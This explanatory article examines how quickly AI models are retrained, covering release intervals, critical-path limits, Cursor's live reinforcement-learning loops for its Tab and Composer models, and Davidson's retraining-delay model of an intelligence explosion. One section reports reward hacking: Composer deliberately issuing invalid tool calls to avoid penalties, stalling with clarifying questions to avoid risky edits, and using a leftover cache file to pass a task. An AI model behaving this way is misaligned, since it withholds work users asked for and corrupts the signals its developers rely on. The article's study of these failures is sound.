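# How quickly AI models can be retrained: the limits set by compute, testing and rollout

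## What a retraining cycle is and how its length is measured

In a retraining cycle, the developer of an AI model collects data on the version in use, trains a better version, tests it and replaces the old one. The large language models behind chatbots and coding agents, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, improve in this way. Training sets a model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. The weights usually stay the same after release, even when users correct the model's mistakes.

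Developers can change a product without changing the model's weights. Since July 2026, Claude's memory has been a set of written entries that the model reads and updates during conversations, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. GPT-5.2 became about 40% faster in February 2026 with no change to its weights, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. Developers also rewrite a model's standing instructions and adjust how long it thinks before answering. Such changes can make a product much more useful, but they give the same model different things to read or more time to work. The model's skill at using them comes from its weights, so the developer has to make a new version to improve that skill.

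Some people doubt that AI of this kind can be dangerous, because its weights stay fixed during use. People get very good at a job, or at a crime, by trying things, failing, and keeping what worked. A model with fixed weights starts every conversation from the same place, so its overseers can take their time studying it, and a defence that stops it today will probably stop it next month. On this view, AI remains a tool unless it is capable of continual learning, meaning learning that goes on during use.

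The reply is that the developer and all the copies of the model, taken as one system, do learn, though in jumps. Millions of copies work at once, the developer gathers records of how they did, and the next version starts out with lessons from all of them. If a lesson takes a year to reach the deployed model, overseers have a year in which they know what they are facing, but if it takes a day, retraining will be almost as hard to keep up with as continual learning. Some difference would remain even then, because a new version inherits only what the developer's training rewarded, and what one copy worked out about one firm's unusual accounting software may never reach it. The sceptic's argument therefore gets weaker as cycles get shorter, but even very short cycles don't quite refute it.

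### Six stages and three kinds of update

Developers train a model in two phases. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment in a vast body of text and other data, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. This produces a base model, which contains a lot of knowledge but is not yet much use as an assistant. Post-training is all the training that follows. Most of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment that they can test, deploy or go back to.

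A retraining cycle has six stages. In data collection, the developer gathers evidence of how the deployed model performed, such as users' ratings, edits they kept or discarded, and tasks that failed. Reinforcement learning turns that evidence into new weights. In evaluation, the developer runs the new checkpoint through set tasks and compares its scores with the old version's. In red-teaming, people or other AI systems deliberately try to make the model misbehave. In a staged rollout, the developer gives the new version to a small share of users first and widens access as long as no serious problem appears. GPT-5.6, for example, began as a limited release, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release*. In incident response, the developer finds a fault that the earlier stages missed, reverses the update and fixes the fault. In June 2025,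 for example, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

The length of a retraining cycle depends heavily on how much of the model the developer changes. A production update makes a small change to a deployed model's weights by training directly on its users' reactions. The coding company Cursor has completed one in about five hours. A post-training update produces a new version by training an existing base model further, mostly with reinforcement learning. A full retrain starts from scratch and includes pretraining.

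It can be hard to tell from outside which kind a given release was. OpenAI updated its everyday chat model GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026 and again on 16 March, the second time to improve its tone and cut teaser-style phrases. OpenAI gave the purpose of these changes but not the method, so they may have been production updates or light post-training updates. *GPT-5.5 Explained*, a post by Kim on a software vendor's blog, describes GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, as OpenAI's first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. That would put almost fourteen months between full retrains, with GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 all built on older base models. A vendor's blog is weak evidence of what goes on inside OpenAI, but a pattern of many releases for each pretraining run is plausible.

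### Cycle time and release interval

Cycle time is the time from collecting data for a new model version to having that version in full use. The release interval is the time between two successive releases. The two would be equal if a developer finished each cycle before starting the next, but large developers overlap their cycles.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends, is 30 April, according to *gpt-6-astra is live in both the default and svip groups* (2026), a notice from APIYI, a reseller of model access. So at least 126 days passed between the end of that part of data collection and the release. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 on 9 July. The interval between the two flagships was therefore 56 days, less than half the time from Astra's cutoff to its release.

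Google's work on successive generations also overlapped. It began pretraining Gemini 4 in July 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026). In early September it released Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model of the older generation (IT之家, *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显*, 2026). The Gemini 4 series had prices by late November, when the programmer Willison (2026) complained that they were confusing.

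When retraining cycles overlap, a developer can shorten the interval between releases without shortening the cycle. Suppose a cycle takes 120 days and the developer starts a new one every 30 days. Users then see a new model every month. But if a flaw is discovered on the day version 1 is released, it is too late to change the data behind versions 2, 3 and 4, which are already under way. The fix goes into version 5, which appears 120 days later, unless the developer manages to patch an earlier version during post-training. Cycle time is therefore a better measure of how quickly flaws found in deployed models are corrected in later ones, while the release interval measures how often people have to get used to a new model.

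The cycle continues after release day because users still have to move to the new model. Cawley (2026) reported in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that AI models had a half-life of six weeks in data from Vercel, which hosts web applications, and that most traffic went to models less than two months old. Vercel's customers are software developers and probably switch faster than most users. OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 available in ChatGPT until 14 October 2026, nearly six months after its release, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

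### The release record, 2023 to 2026

Public figures on the pace of AI development nearly always measure the time between releases. A chart that spread on X in September 2026 put the average gap between major OpenAI and Anthropic releases at 73 days in 2023 and 18 days in 2026. 新智元, which relayed the chart, also counted 14 flagship models from the two companies in the 265 days to 22 September, or one every 19 days.

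Counting launches on the companies' own pages gives much the same result. Anthropic lists nine in that period: Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. OpenAI lists six main ones: GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna together. Fifteen launches in 265 days is one every 17.7 days. Which launches to count is a matter of judgement, and adding GPT-5.2-Codex and the small GPT-5.4 models lowers the figure to 15.6 days.

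The five releases in 2023 work out to an average of one every 73 days. GPT-4 and the first Claude both came out on 14 March, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts GPT-4 as rival Anthropic rolls out new Claude chatbot* (2023). GPT-4 Turbo followed in November, and the other two were Claude 2 and Claude 2.1.

The average time between releases across a group of companies gets shorter whenever another company's releases are added. 新智元 added ten Chinese developers, which together had released at least 28 flagship models, and calculated that a new flagship appeared somewhere in the world about every six days. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, reposted the chart and forecast that at this rate there would be a new model every day by early 2027. That could happen even if no model's retraining cycle gets shorter.

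The interval between models in the same line is more informative. The table gives the dates for Anthropic's Opus line and for OpenAI's general-purpose flagships in the versions it sells to software developers. It leaves out GPT-5.3, which appeared only as a coding model and a chat model.

| Claude Opus | Released | Days since previous | OpenAI flagship | Released | Days since previous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
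| 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | – | GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | – |
| 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 73 | GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 84 |
| 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 70 | GPT-5.5 | 24 Apr 2026 | 50 |
| 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 | GPT-5.6 | 9 Jul 2026 | 76 |
| 5 | 24 Jul 2026 | 57 | GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | 56 |
| 5.5 | 22 Sep 2026 | 60 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 Nov 2026 | 75 |

The average gap between releases is 60 days for Opus and 68 for OpenAI, and neither column shows a steady fall over the year. Over a longer span, the gaps have clearly shortened. The agency Digital Applied puts the usual gap between a single company's frontier releases at about six months from 2023 to the middle of 2025, and GPT-4 Turbo came almost eight months after GPT-4. Releases within one line are therefore roughly three times as frequent as they were. Part of the larger drop in the pooled figure must come from companies selling more lines at the same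 time.

The Japanese newspaper Nikkei also found that the average gap between new American and Chinese models has fallen by two-thirds, to 44 days since April 2026, according to a Chinese summary, 财闻's *中美AI模型开发周期缩短至1/3，平均44天* (2026). The summary's headline calls this the development cycle, but it is the time between releases. Cycle times have probably fallen too since 2023, but release dates alone cannot show by how much.

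### The critical path and Amdahl's law

The shortest possible cycle time depends on which steps must wait for others. For example, reinforcement learning cannot start without data, and red-teamers need a checkpoint to test. The longest chain of steps that must happen one after another is called the critical path, and adding people or chips cannot get a version out in less time than that chain takes.

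When steps run in parallel, shortening one brings the release forward only if it is the longest. Suppose evaluation takes four days and red-teaming ten, and both start on the same day. Cutting evaluation to an hour does not change the release date, because red-teaming still takes ten days. Cutting red-teaming to two days brings the release forward by six days, not eight, because evaluation still takes four.

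Amdahl's law puts a number on how much a partial speed-up can achieve. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the underlying point in 1967 about computers with many processors, and it holds for any sequence of tasks. Let *T* be the present length of the cycle and *f* the share of it that automation can speed up, and let that share run *s* times faster. The new length is

*T*(1 − *f* + *f*/*s*).

The term 1 − *f* is the share of the cycle that automation does not speed up, and *f*/*s* is what remains of the rest after the speed-up. Say a cycle takes 30 days and automation can speed up two thirds of it. At a tenfold speed-up, the 20 automatable days become 2, the other 10 stay, and the cycle takes 12 days. At a hundredfold, it takes 10.2 days, and it can never fall below 10. After the tenfold speed-up, cutting three days from the fixed part would save more time than any further speed-up, because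 only 2 automatable days remain. To shorten the same cycle to a single day, a developer would have to automate at least 29 of the 30 days. The formula treats the cycle as a single sequence of steps, so *f* has to be a share of the critical path, not of all the work that people and machines do.

The minimum length of a retraining cycle depends on the days that can't be cut, and days might remain for four reasons. One reason is physical. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the steps have to run in order, and each takes chips a certain time to compute. Faster chips and better algorithms shorten training, while more chips help only up to a point.

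Other minimums are statistical. A fault that occurs once in a million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in the first hundred thousand. More users per day would shorten the wait for it to appear, but a more capable model would not.

People also limit how short a cycle can be. Experts take days to probe a model, managers take time to decide, and customers have to adapt. 新智元 describes software settings that worked with Claude Opus 5 and produced errors with Opus 5.5 two months later. In a CNBC interview reported by IT之家, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the rush of releases in early September 2026 partly to everyone being back from summer holidays. Developers can shorten these minimum times by automating the work or deciding to skip it.

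Legal minimums are waiting periods set by a government or by a company's own policy. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) points to a White House plan to vet the most advanced models before their wide release. Technology can't shorten these waits, but whoever wrote the rule can quickly abolish it. Doing so may save little time if the wait is also needed to gather evidence. For example, a company might limit each new version to a small share of users for two weeks because it takes that long to see enough use. If it dropped the rule, it would still need the two weeks to collect the same evidence.

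## The view that the cycle can shrink to hours

The most optimistic view is that a whole retraining cycle can take hours. If users react quickly to a model's work and software handles training, testing and deployment, no step has to wait for a person. The best evidence comes from Cursor, a company that makes a program for writing code with AI. It has updated two of its own models this way, a small one called Tab and a much larger one called Composer. SpaceX bought the company in 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build in November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*), but nearly everything written about its training methods uses the old name.

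### Tab: a new checkpoint every two hours

Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. By September 2025 it was handling over 400 million requests a day, which gave Cursor a large record of which suggestions programmers accepted and which they ignored. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how they trained the model on that record.

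They wanted Tab to offer a suggestion only if it had a reasonable chance of being right, say 25%. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward will make suggestions above that threshold and make none below it. Cursor's actual reward also depended on the length of a suggestion and the chance to make further ones elsewhere in the code.

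To raise the reward, Cursor used a policy gradient method, a common form of reinforcement learning. The model's behaviour varies a little at random, and the weights move in the direction given by the average of

*R*(*s*, *a*) ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*).

Here *s* is the state of the user's code, *a* is what the model did, *R* is the reward, and *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model does *a* in that state. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the weights that would raise this probability fastest.

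The formula holds only if it averages over actions taken by the model being trained. After each update, the existing data comes from the previous version. Cursor therefore needs on-policy data, meaning data generated by the current version, and can get it only by putting that version in front of users, so each training step requires a new deployment. Rolling out a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours, which corresponds to roughly 25 to 33 million requests.

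The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before it, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and programmers got about as much useful help with fewer interruptions. This is mostly an improvement in when Tab makes suggestions, and is little evidence that it got better at writing code.

### Composer: the five-hour loop

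Composer does longer jobs, in which it reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps to complete a task the user describes. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes updating Composer as often as every five hours for users of Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model.

The loop starts with software in the user's copy of Cursor that records how people respond to Composer's work. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of words or code) from these interactions and converts them into rewards. It keeps the exact method secret. In Sequoia Capital's May 2026 podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said only that Cursor looks for signs that a user was happy or unhappy with a response.

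A training program then calculates and applies changes to all the weights. Cursor runs automated tests on the new checkpoint to look for regressions, which are things the model used to do better. One of the tests is CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from Cursor engineers' own coding sessions. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and collects the next round of data from it.

Copying the weights to the servers takes very little of the five hours, even though Composer 2 has 1.04 trillion of them. Each update changes them so slightly that the differences compress to a few gigabytes, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies the serving system, said on the same podcast that a transfer usually takes less than a minute and that the servers pause for perhaps 30 seconds to load the update. Those figures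 come from Composer 2's main training run, but Cursor uses the same technology for its live updates.

Jackson and colleagues want on-policy data for Composer too, partly because training on stale data can push a change too far. Suppose users of one version prefer shorter answers, and a single update makes the answers short enough. Further training on the old data would keep shortening them, because that data contains no reactions to the new answers.

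The loop also needs large batches of data, because each user's reaction is a noisy measure of how well the model did. In simulated training, a developer can have the model try the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the scores, so that a hard task doesn't count against it. With a real user the model gets one attempt, and a complaint may mean that it did badly, that the request was unclear or that the task was impossible. Averaging over many users reduces this noise, but halving it takes four times as much data.

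Cassano called the method "pretty inefficient", because each update has to be large and chips stand idle while fresh data comes in. Simulated training avoids most of the idling by letting attempts and updates overlap, though this makes the data slightly stale. Dzhulgakov put one step of simulated training at 5 to 15 minutes, so 20 to 60 steps fit into the five hours of Cursor's live loop, which is very fast for a release cycle but slow for reinforcement learning.

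### How large the gains were

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, giving some users the updated model while others kept the old one. The updated model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%.

If these are relative changes, as is usual in such tests, 80 surviving edits out of every 100 would become about 82, ten complaints would become 9.7, and a 30-second wait would become 27 seconds. A company with many users has good reason to want such gains, but hardly any individual user would notice the first two. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many updates or days it took to produce these gains, so the figures don't show how quickly the model improved.

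The case for short cycles depends on that rate, because small gains matter a great deal only if they keep compounding several times a day instead of running out after a week. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) provides limited evidence that gains can continue past the first round. Its experiment trained Qwen3-8B, a model less than a hundredth the size of Composer 2, on recorded feedback, deployed it on new tasks where a program played the user, and trained it again on the reactions. Every training method in the comparison produced gains in both rounds. However, two rounds with simulated users don't show whether gains would continue through months of updates with real users.

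### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Reward hacking is when a model finds a way to raise its reward without doing the job better. Jackson and colleagues consider it a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, because the model can learn to exploit a flaw anywhere in the production system, from data collection to the reward calculation. They report two cases.

In one, Composer learned to deliberately issue invalid tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs, on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding examples with an invalid call, so these attempts could never earn a negative reward. If a success earns 1, a failure earns −1 and a discarded attempt counts as 0, a real attempt with a 30% chance of success earns −0.4 on average, which is worse than the 0 for an invalid call.

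The reward for Tab has the same structure, in that the model always scores zero for doing nothing. Tab's designers wanted it to do nothing when it was unlikely to succeed, whereas a Composer user has asked for work and wants it done. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they noticed it.

The other case was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it was never penalised for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Any one of these conversations could look reasonable, because asking is often the right response to a vague request. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive never reversed, however rarely Composer made edits, and its editing rate fell steeply. Cursor caught this through monitoring and changed the reward function.

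Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are nevertheless harder to get away with in live training. A model can pass a simulated test without doing the task properly, but real users react when their work isn't done, so each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report. Cursor's later experience with simulation gives this some support. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how some of the training tasks required the model to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a program. The model once found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what a deleted function had looked like. Cursor needed AI monitoring tools to find and diagnose such workarounds.

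But a user's annoyance helps only if it affects the reward, and Cursor was discarding the relevant records in the case of the broken tool calls. Users also can't object to a fault they don't see. A programmer may keep an edit with a security hole for months, and a reward based on kept edits would count it as a success. With nearly five updates a day, many versions could go out before anyone found the hole.

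### How far the case generalizes

Other companies could use much of this approach. The largest AI companies have far more users than Cursor and could fill a batch sooner, and Fireworks already helps other customers with reinforcement learning. The loop can also be used with strong models. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives Composer 2.5 a score of 63 on an independent index of coding agents, compared with 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5, both at high reasoning settings.

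The five-hour cycle depends on quick feedback, however. When Jackson and colleagues wrote, most interactions were short, and users responded to Composer's suggested edits within an hour. They expect agents to work for longer in the background and check in with the user every few hours or less often. Each response will then be more informative, because it concerns a finished piece of work, but it will arrive later. Cassano said that Cursor was still trying to shorten the interval between updates but would eventually have to lengthen it again for this reason. If so, these cycles will get longer as models become more capable.

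Programming also suits the method unusually well. Cassano described Cursor's goal as only software engineering inside Cursor, where an edit that stays in the code is a fairly good sign of success. Someone who asks a chatbot about a contract or chest pain, by contrast, may be pleased with a wrong answer. OpenAI or Anthropic could probably run a similar loop on their coding products, but if the same model also answers medical questions, they would have to check that training on programmers' responses hadn't changed its medical answers.

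Live feedback can't produce a good model from scratch, because people don't use bad models and so give them no feedback. Dzhulgakov called the method a "cherry on top". Before applying it to Composer 2, Cursor took Kimi K2.5, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot, and trained it further on code and then on simulated tasks. Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% on CursorBench, Composer 1.5 scored 44.2% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. A benchmark score and the share of edits that users keep are different measures, but the live updates to Composer 1.5 seem unlikely to have produced a gain that large.

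Although Cursor could update a model every five hours, it delivered its larger improvements as separate releases, about as far apart as Anthropic's and OpenAI's major versions. Composer 2 came out on 19 March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic*, 2026), and Composer 2.5 followed 60 days later, on 18 May (ChatAI, *Cursor Unveils Composer 2.5 as AI Coding Tool Race Heats Up*, 2026). Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same Kimi checkpoint as Composer 2, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks. Grok 4.5, which Cursor trained jointly with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, came out 51 days after Composer 2.5, on 8 July (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

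User data went into the slower releases as well. Grok 4.5's training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*. Grok 4.7 later got a new, larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning, weighted towards problems that take many hours, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*. Neither the new base model nor the longer run would fit into a five-hour loop. The optimistic view is probably most defensible as a claim that fast updates will fill the gaps between big releases. Even then, a developer can't simply copy weight changes into a model with a different base, so the new model has to relearn the same improvements from stored data or new use.

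The biggest difference from a frontier release is in safety testing. The tests that Jackson and colleagues describe are meant to prevent the release of a worse product. The technical report also lists tests of how Composer handles ambiguous requests, instructions and interruptions, whether it refrains from editing when someone only asks a question, and how good its code is. Neither account describes a test for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks. Cursor announced new cybersecurity safeguards for Grok 4.5, and a model card for Grok 4.7 reports safeguard evaluations, but those were separate releases.

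Lighter checks on five-hour updates can miss a large cumulative change. The case for them is that a single update may change very little, but up to 288 such updates fit into the 60 days between Composer 2 and Composer 2.5. If a developer compares each version only with the one before, every update can look harmless even as the model becomes very different from the last version that had a full set of safety tests.

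### Who else expects hourly updates

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), by developers of reinforcement learning software, called Cursor's Tab the first successful use of reinforcement learning to improve a live service. More than a year later, Cursor still appears to be the only company that has published a detailed account of updating a large language model several times a day. GitHub has a similar feature that suggests a programmer's next edit, but it improves the underlying model through separate releases, using filtered data and examples from larger models. Other companies may be making such frequent updates without announcing them, since OpenAI, for example, does not always explain how it changed a model.

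Ashvin Nair, a researcher at Cursor, argued on the Latent Space podcast that the company is uniquely placed for continual learning because its product and machine learning teams sit next to each other and a programmer's whole workflow, from code to logs and debugging, takes place inside the product. This is a good argument for Cursor's prospects, but it also implies that most companies would find the loop hard to copy. Will Brown and Johannes Hagemann of Prime Intellect, which sells training tools, are more hopeful about other companies. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, they predict that successful AI companies will train models on their own products as Cursor does, though a company could do that while releasing a new model only every few months.

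Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed go further, and have started a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They argue in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned is an approximation that needs constant updating. A well-known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, but Sutton calls it "totally curable". He also thinks language models amount to only about a quarter of intelligence, so this is more a case for building a different kind of AI than a forecast of how OpenAI or Google will update their models.

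The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects learning from deployment to spread through the industry. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), he points out that AI safety rules assume a developer finishes training a model before deploying it, and predicts that this boundary between training and deployment will disappear. It already has for Tab and Composer, since each version that users receive also supplies the training data for the next. How far the practice spreads will depend partly on how much models can learn without changing their weights. If a model can pick up a firm's habits by reading the firm's files and notes during a task, its developer has less to gain from retraining it every few hours.

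## The view that training from scratch keeps major advances months apart

Cursor's five-hour updates adjust an existing model. According to a second view, major advances need a better base model, which requires a full retrain that takes about three months. Small improvements might then reach users several times a day, but a big one would have to wait for the next training run to finish, however quickly researchers thought of it.

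Tom Davidson tested this argument in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. He imagines a time when AI systems do all AI research. They write better AI software, which makes them better researchers, so progress keeps speeding up even without new chips. Davidson calls this a software intelligence explosion, and he concludes that the need to retrain would slow it but not stop it. The explosion takes about 20% longer under one of his two methods and about three times as long under the other.

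### Five doublings become six

In this kind of model, software has doubled when the same chips can do what used to take twice as many. Each doubling makes the AI researchers more productive, but each is also harder to achieve than the last, so the pace of progress rises more slowly than the software improves. Davidson's best guess is that software must double about five times, a 32-fold gain, before progress is twice as fast. He thinks the number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

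He then adds retraining as a second step. The developer improves the software, retrains the AI with it, and repeats. To complete this loop in half the time, the developer has to halve the time each step takes. Halving the first takes five software doublings, and halving the second takes one more. A method that makes training twice as efficient lets the developer train either a better model in the same three months or an equally good model in six weeks. If the developer chooses six weeks, that doubling doesn't improve the model, so the pace of progress now doubles after six software doublings instead of five.

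A short calculation shows how much delay this causes. Let *d* be the time one doubling takes at the starting pace, and *N* the number of doublings needed to double the pace. Each doubling then takes a little less time than the one before, and infinitely many of them fit into a finite time,

*T* = *dN* / ln 2.

Real progress would hit some other limit before capabilities became infinite, but *T* is a convenient measure of how fast the explosion goes. If software doubles once a month at the start, *T* is 7.2 months for *N* = 5 and 8.7 months for *N* = 6, which is 20% longer.

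The proportional effect of retraining depends heavily on *N*. In a very aggressive scenario, where a single doubling of software is enough to double the pace, retraining raises the requirement from one doubling to two and *T* from 1.4 months to 2.9. Retraining adds about a month and a half in both cases, which is a small part of a slow explosion but half of a very fast one, so it does most to rule out the most extreme forecasts.

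Assuming that software research and training happen one after the other probably overstates the delay. Davidson points out that researchers keep improving software while a model is training.

### The spreadsheet model

Davidson's other method is a spreadsheet that models the explosion from its first day. At the start, an AI that can do all AI research has just finished a 100-day training run, and software is improving about ten times as fast as in 2025, doubling roughly every month. In the version without retraining, all the compute goes into research, and every discovery immediately makes the AI more productive. In the version with retraining, half the compute goes into research and half into training the AI further with the latest methods.

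In the second version, researchers have training methods four times as efficient after 60 days, but the AI has improved much less, and it will be long before they have the far better AI those methods make possible. The AI's effective training (the compute it has received, weighted by the efficiency of the methods used) is only 1.6 times what it was at the start, because 60 days on half the chips adds little to the original 100 days.

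The table gives the number of months until capabilities become infinite in the model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Davidson's central case is the row for three doublings, where retraining lengthens the explosion from 5 months to 16, or to 10 if the first run took 30 days. But his best guess in the theoretical part was five doublings, and the nearest row gives 27 months, or 16 with a 30-day first run. His preferred value therefore implies a slower explosion than his headline figures. The Forethought note has the AI improving a hundredfold by day 200 in its text but thirteenfold in its table, so the spreadsheet's exact path deserves little trust.

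For three doublings, the theoretical method would predict that the time needed grows by a third, from 5 months to about 7, far less than the spreadsheet's 16. The two methods disagree because they assume different training times when the explosion begins. In the theoretical method, developers shorten their runs as progress speeds up, so by the time progress is ten times as fast, a 100-day run has shrunk to about 10 days. The spreadsheet starts with progress already ten times as fast and runs still taking 100 days. That would make sense if full automation of AI research came as a surprise, before anyone had a reason to shorten training. If automation comes gradually, the smaller delay is more realistic.

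Davidson's analysis of retraining leaves out improvements that don't need a full retrain, such as better prompting, better use of tools, more efficient ways of running the model and perhaps fine-tuning. He accepts that if these improvements are large, a very fast intelligence explosion could happen without a new base model. He also assumes that a method needing half the compute takes half the time, but concedes that this is true only if developers can spread the work efficiently over their chips. If they can't, as often happens in reinforcement learning, retraining could take much longer.

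### How long training runs last

Three months was a reasonable figure for a training run when Davidson wrote. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, lists 95 days for GPT-4, 100 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Llama 3.1-405B and 90 for Grok 3, which came out in February 2025. Grok 3's run used about 17 times as many arithmetic operations as GPT-4's but took five fewer days, evidently because developers used more and faster chips. Three months therefore looks more like a length that suits developers than a physical minimum.

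Developers also have a reason not to let runs get too long. Suppose a run has to finish by a fixed date. A later start means better chips and methods for the whole run, but fewer days to use them. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g* per year, a run of length *L* achieves an amount of effective training proportional to

*L* e^(−*gL*),

which is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. If only chips improved, the best length would be 3.55 years, by Epoch AI's original figures. Better methods shorten it a great deal. In a later estimate, Epoch AI had methods improving threefold a year and chips by a factor of 1.35, which gives a best length of 8.6 months. Frontier runs had been getting about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and on that trend they would reach the limit around May 2027.

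The same formula applies to Davidson's spreadsheet. If software doubles every month, 1/*g* is about six weeks. A developer who expected that pace would have no reason to plan a 100-day run, so the 30-day column is the better guide unless no one expects the speed-up.

Grok 3 is the most recent frontier model for which Epoch lists the length of the training run, and the evidence for 2026 is less direct. Google pretrained, post-trained and tested Gemini 4 in at most five months, from July to late November.

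Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the company's training that AI developers usually keep secret in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That total includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, as backslashN points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), citing a clarification on Twitter.

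At the average speed of Grok 3's run, 10²⁶ operations would take 26 days. Anthropic could therefore have trained most of its 2026 models in under a month with the computing power that xAI had in early 2025. It may instead have used fewer chips for longer and kept the rest for experiments, since Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. His figures show that a developer no longer needs three months on the largest clusters to produce a very strong model. He also thinks a company could stay at the frontier with runs below 10²⁶ operations without slowing its research, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

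Any exceptions may be the models that matter most for this argument. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov says he thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could well be above the line. He suggests 3 × 10²⁶ operations as a possible figure for Fable 5, which would take 77 days at Grok 3's training speed. For a still larger model, whose pretraining Anthropic has put off until January 2027, he guesses 1.5 × 10²⁷. That would take more than a year at the same speed, and finishing in three months would require over four times the computing power. These are an outsider's guesses, but if they are roughly right, a full retrain of the biggest model can still take months, even though smaller models need much less time.

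### How many releases share a base model

If every major advance needed a full retrain, models with the same base should be about equally capable. Pretraining loss offers a way to check this, because it measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, and later reinforcement learning doesn't affect it. Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's losses in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. The table shows some of these losses, as relayed by 机器之心, beside scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines many tests. The two companies measure loss on different text, so one company's losses can't be compared with the other's.

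| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

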